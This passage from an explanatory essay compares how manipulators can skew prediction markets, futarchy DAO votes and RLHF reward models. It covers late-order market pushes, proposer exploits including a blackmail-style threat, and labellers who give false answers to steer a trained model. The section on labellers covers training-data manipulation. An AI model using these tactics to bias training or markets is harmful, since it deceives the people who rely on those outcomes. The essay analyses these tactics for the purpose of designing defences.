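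These late orders affected who won. A side with a 90% to 100% chance just before the close normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when an unusually large late push went against it. Dai and colleagues identified 821 of the roughly 243,000 wallets that traded the contract as manipulators. Over two months, in the windows with the largest pushes, these wallets made $8.2 million and ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The manipulators broke even in the other windows.

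In August Polymarket began paying according to an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect. The wallets that met the definition of a manipulator in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in the manipulated windows over that period, and $8,000 in the next 79 days. Dai and colleagues had picked those wallets for their profits, so some decline was likely anyway, but the unusual orders on Binance largely disappeared too. The town could apply the same idea by paying contracts on the average of several surveys held on different dates, so that nobody could change the result much by influencing one survey.

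### How proposers can exploit a token price

People who write proposals have an advantage in a decision market because a proposal can pay them far more than they lose on their bets. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) uses hypothetical figures to describe several ways to exploit this in a DAO that passes a proposal when the pass price is at least 2% above the fail price.

In one example, a proposer asks a DAO for $1 million for consulting work it does not need. The fail price is $1.00, and the payment would make each token worth 98 cents. To pass the proposal, she offers to buy pass-tokens at $1.02, losing 4 cents on each. If other people sell her 10 million tokens, she loses $400,000 and gains $1 million. If the proposal fails, the exchange cancels her trades and she loses only the cost of submitting it. To stop her, people would have to sell her more than 25 million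 tokens, enough for her losses to exceed the $1 million. Holders who think the proposal is slightly harmful may not sell, because they would still rather own the token than dollars.

A proposer can also skip useful work if holding up the token price costs her less. Suppose the DAO would pay $300,000 for a project that costs her $180,000 to carry out. If holding up the price costs only $120,000, she can do that and skip the work. She does the work only if traders betting against the project sell so many tokens that holding up the price would cost more than $180,000. The tokens she bought then turn out to be worth what she paid.

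Leaving out details can discourage opponents. In another example, a sceptic thinks a vague proposal has a 60% chance of being bad, in which case he would earn $26,000 by selling pass-tokens. But he sees a 40% chance that the proposer is hiding something valuable, in which case he would lose $60,000. On average he would lose $8,400, so he doesn't sell, even though he thinks the proposal is probably bad.

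The last example is closer to blackmail. A supplier asks for $500,000 for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its support if the proposal fails. Overpaying lowers the token's price to 99 cents if the proposal passes, but the threat lowers it to 96.5 cents if the proposal fails, so the proposal passes. These prices rank the two outcomes correctly. Voters could refuse on principle to pay anyone who makes threats, but that isn't possible under a rule that always picks the higher price.

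One reader replied that traders would lower the token's price by more than the amount taken if such a proposal passed, because approving it would show that the organisation is easy to exploit. He had seen a developer ask an organisation to hire him at above-market pay. The direct cost was only 1% or 2%, but the reader would have valued the organisation's token 5% to 10% lower if the proposal had passed. This is a good argument against the blackmail example when the supplier can do little damage. It is weaker against the consulting payment, because a holder who lowers his valuation but keeps his tokens doesn't move the price.

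*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* proposes that reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading begins. Because the reviewers would judge which proposals are abusive, they could let their friends' proposals through and block their rivals'. The town would also have to decide who appoints them, probably by a vote. Letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal would help with the consulting payment without giving anyone the power to reject proposals, but somebody would still have to risk the money.

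### False answers from labellers

Labellers can influence a model without risking any money. Someone who gives false answers usually gets the same pay as an honest colleague, unless the company detects and rejects those answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who choose their answers to make the finished AI system behave as they want.

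A proof about one recent method of learning from people who disagree shows that a single dishonest labeller can destroy almost all the welfare the system could have provided. In the example given, the labeller disagrees with everyone else about what matters. She pretends to care about a feature that matters to nobody, including her, and this pulls the system towards answers that suit her. The result covers the worst case, so it doesn't show how much damage one person would do to an ordinary reward model.

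Removing every reason to lie can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if honesty is always each labeller's best choice, a method with k labellers can guarantee at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, or 1% with 100 labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In the worst case, such a method either obeys one labeller, whom all the others may disagree with, or chooses between two fixed answers that may both be nearly worthless. Other researchers propose paying labellers in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

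Their own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It fits a separate model to each labeller's comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. If three labellers give weights of 1, 2 and 9 to "short answers", the average is 4 and the median is 2. If the third exaggerates and reports 90, the average rises to 31 but the median stays at 2. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights.

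This requires a lot of data from each person. The guarantee improves with more labellers only if each one also gives many more comparisons. Under their formula, if the number of labellers doubles, each must give about four times as many comparisons to keep one source of error at the same level, so the total number of comparisons rises eightfold. The guarantee also assumes that a weighted sum of known features describes what each person wants, and that the AI system can vary each feature separately. A chatbot can't always do that, since a very short answer usually has to leave something out.

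### Who can push, and who would notice

| Method | Who can push the result | Main cost | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision market | Traders with money, especially those who gain from the decision | Losses on bets that stand | Prices and, on a public blockchain, each wallet's trades |
| One person, one vote | Organised groups and whoever sets the ballot | Campaigning and turnout | The totals, but not who cast which secret ballot |
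| One token, one vote | Anyone who buys enough tokens | The tokens, less whatever they fetch afterwards | Each wallet's votes, if the DAO records them publicly |
| Reward model | The developer and any labeller it hires | Little for the developer, and lost work for a labeller who gets caught | Usually only the finished system's behaviour |

Reward models are the hardest for outsiders to check. Dai and colleagues could trace suspicious profits because Polymarket's trades are public, and a losing candidate can demand a recount. A chatbot's users rarely know who labelled its training data or whether the company discarded any answers. The company can look for labellers whose choices differ sharply from everyone else's, but removing them also removes honest people with rare views.

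No experiment has given the same manipulators the same budget under each method. Researchers could assign participants scores like those in cases X and Y, then let some groups bet, some vote and some train a reward model. In half the groups using each method, two people would secretly earn a bonus if the group chose the car park, and they could spend up to $100 on bets, bribes or extra comparisons. About 200 groups per method would be enough to detect a fall in good decisions from 90% to 75%. The researchers would record how much welfare each group lost, how much the manipulators spent, and how often an auditor using only the public record could identify them.

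A separate test is needed to show how much it matters who the labellers are, and a developer could run it on data it already holds. The developer would train one chatbot on its comparisons as collected and another on the same comparisons, reweighted to match its users by country, age and politics, with an equal total weight for each labeller. A representative sample of users would then rate both chatbots without knowing which was which. If the ratings hardly differed in any group, hiring unrepresentative labellers would matter less than critics fear.
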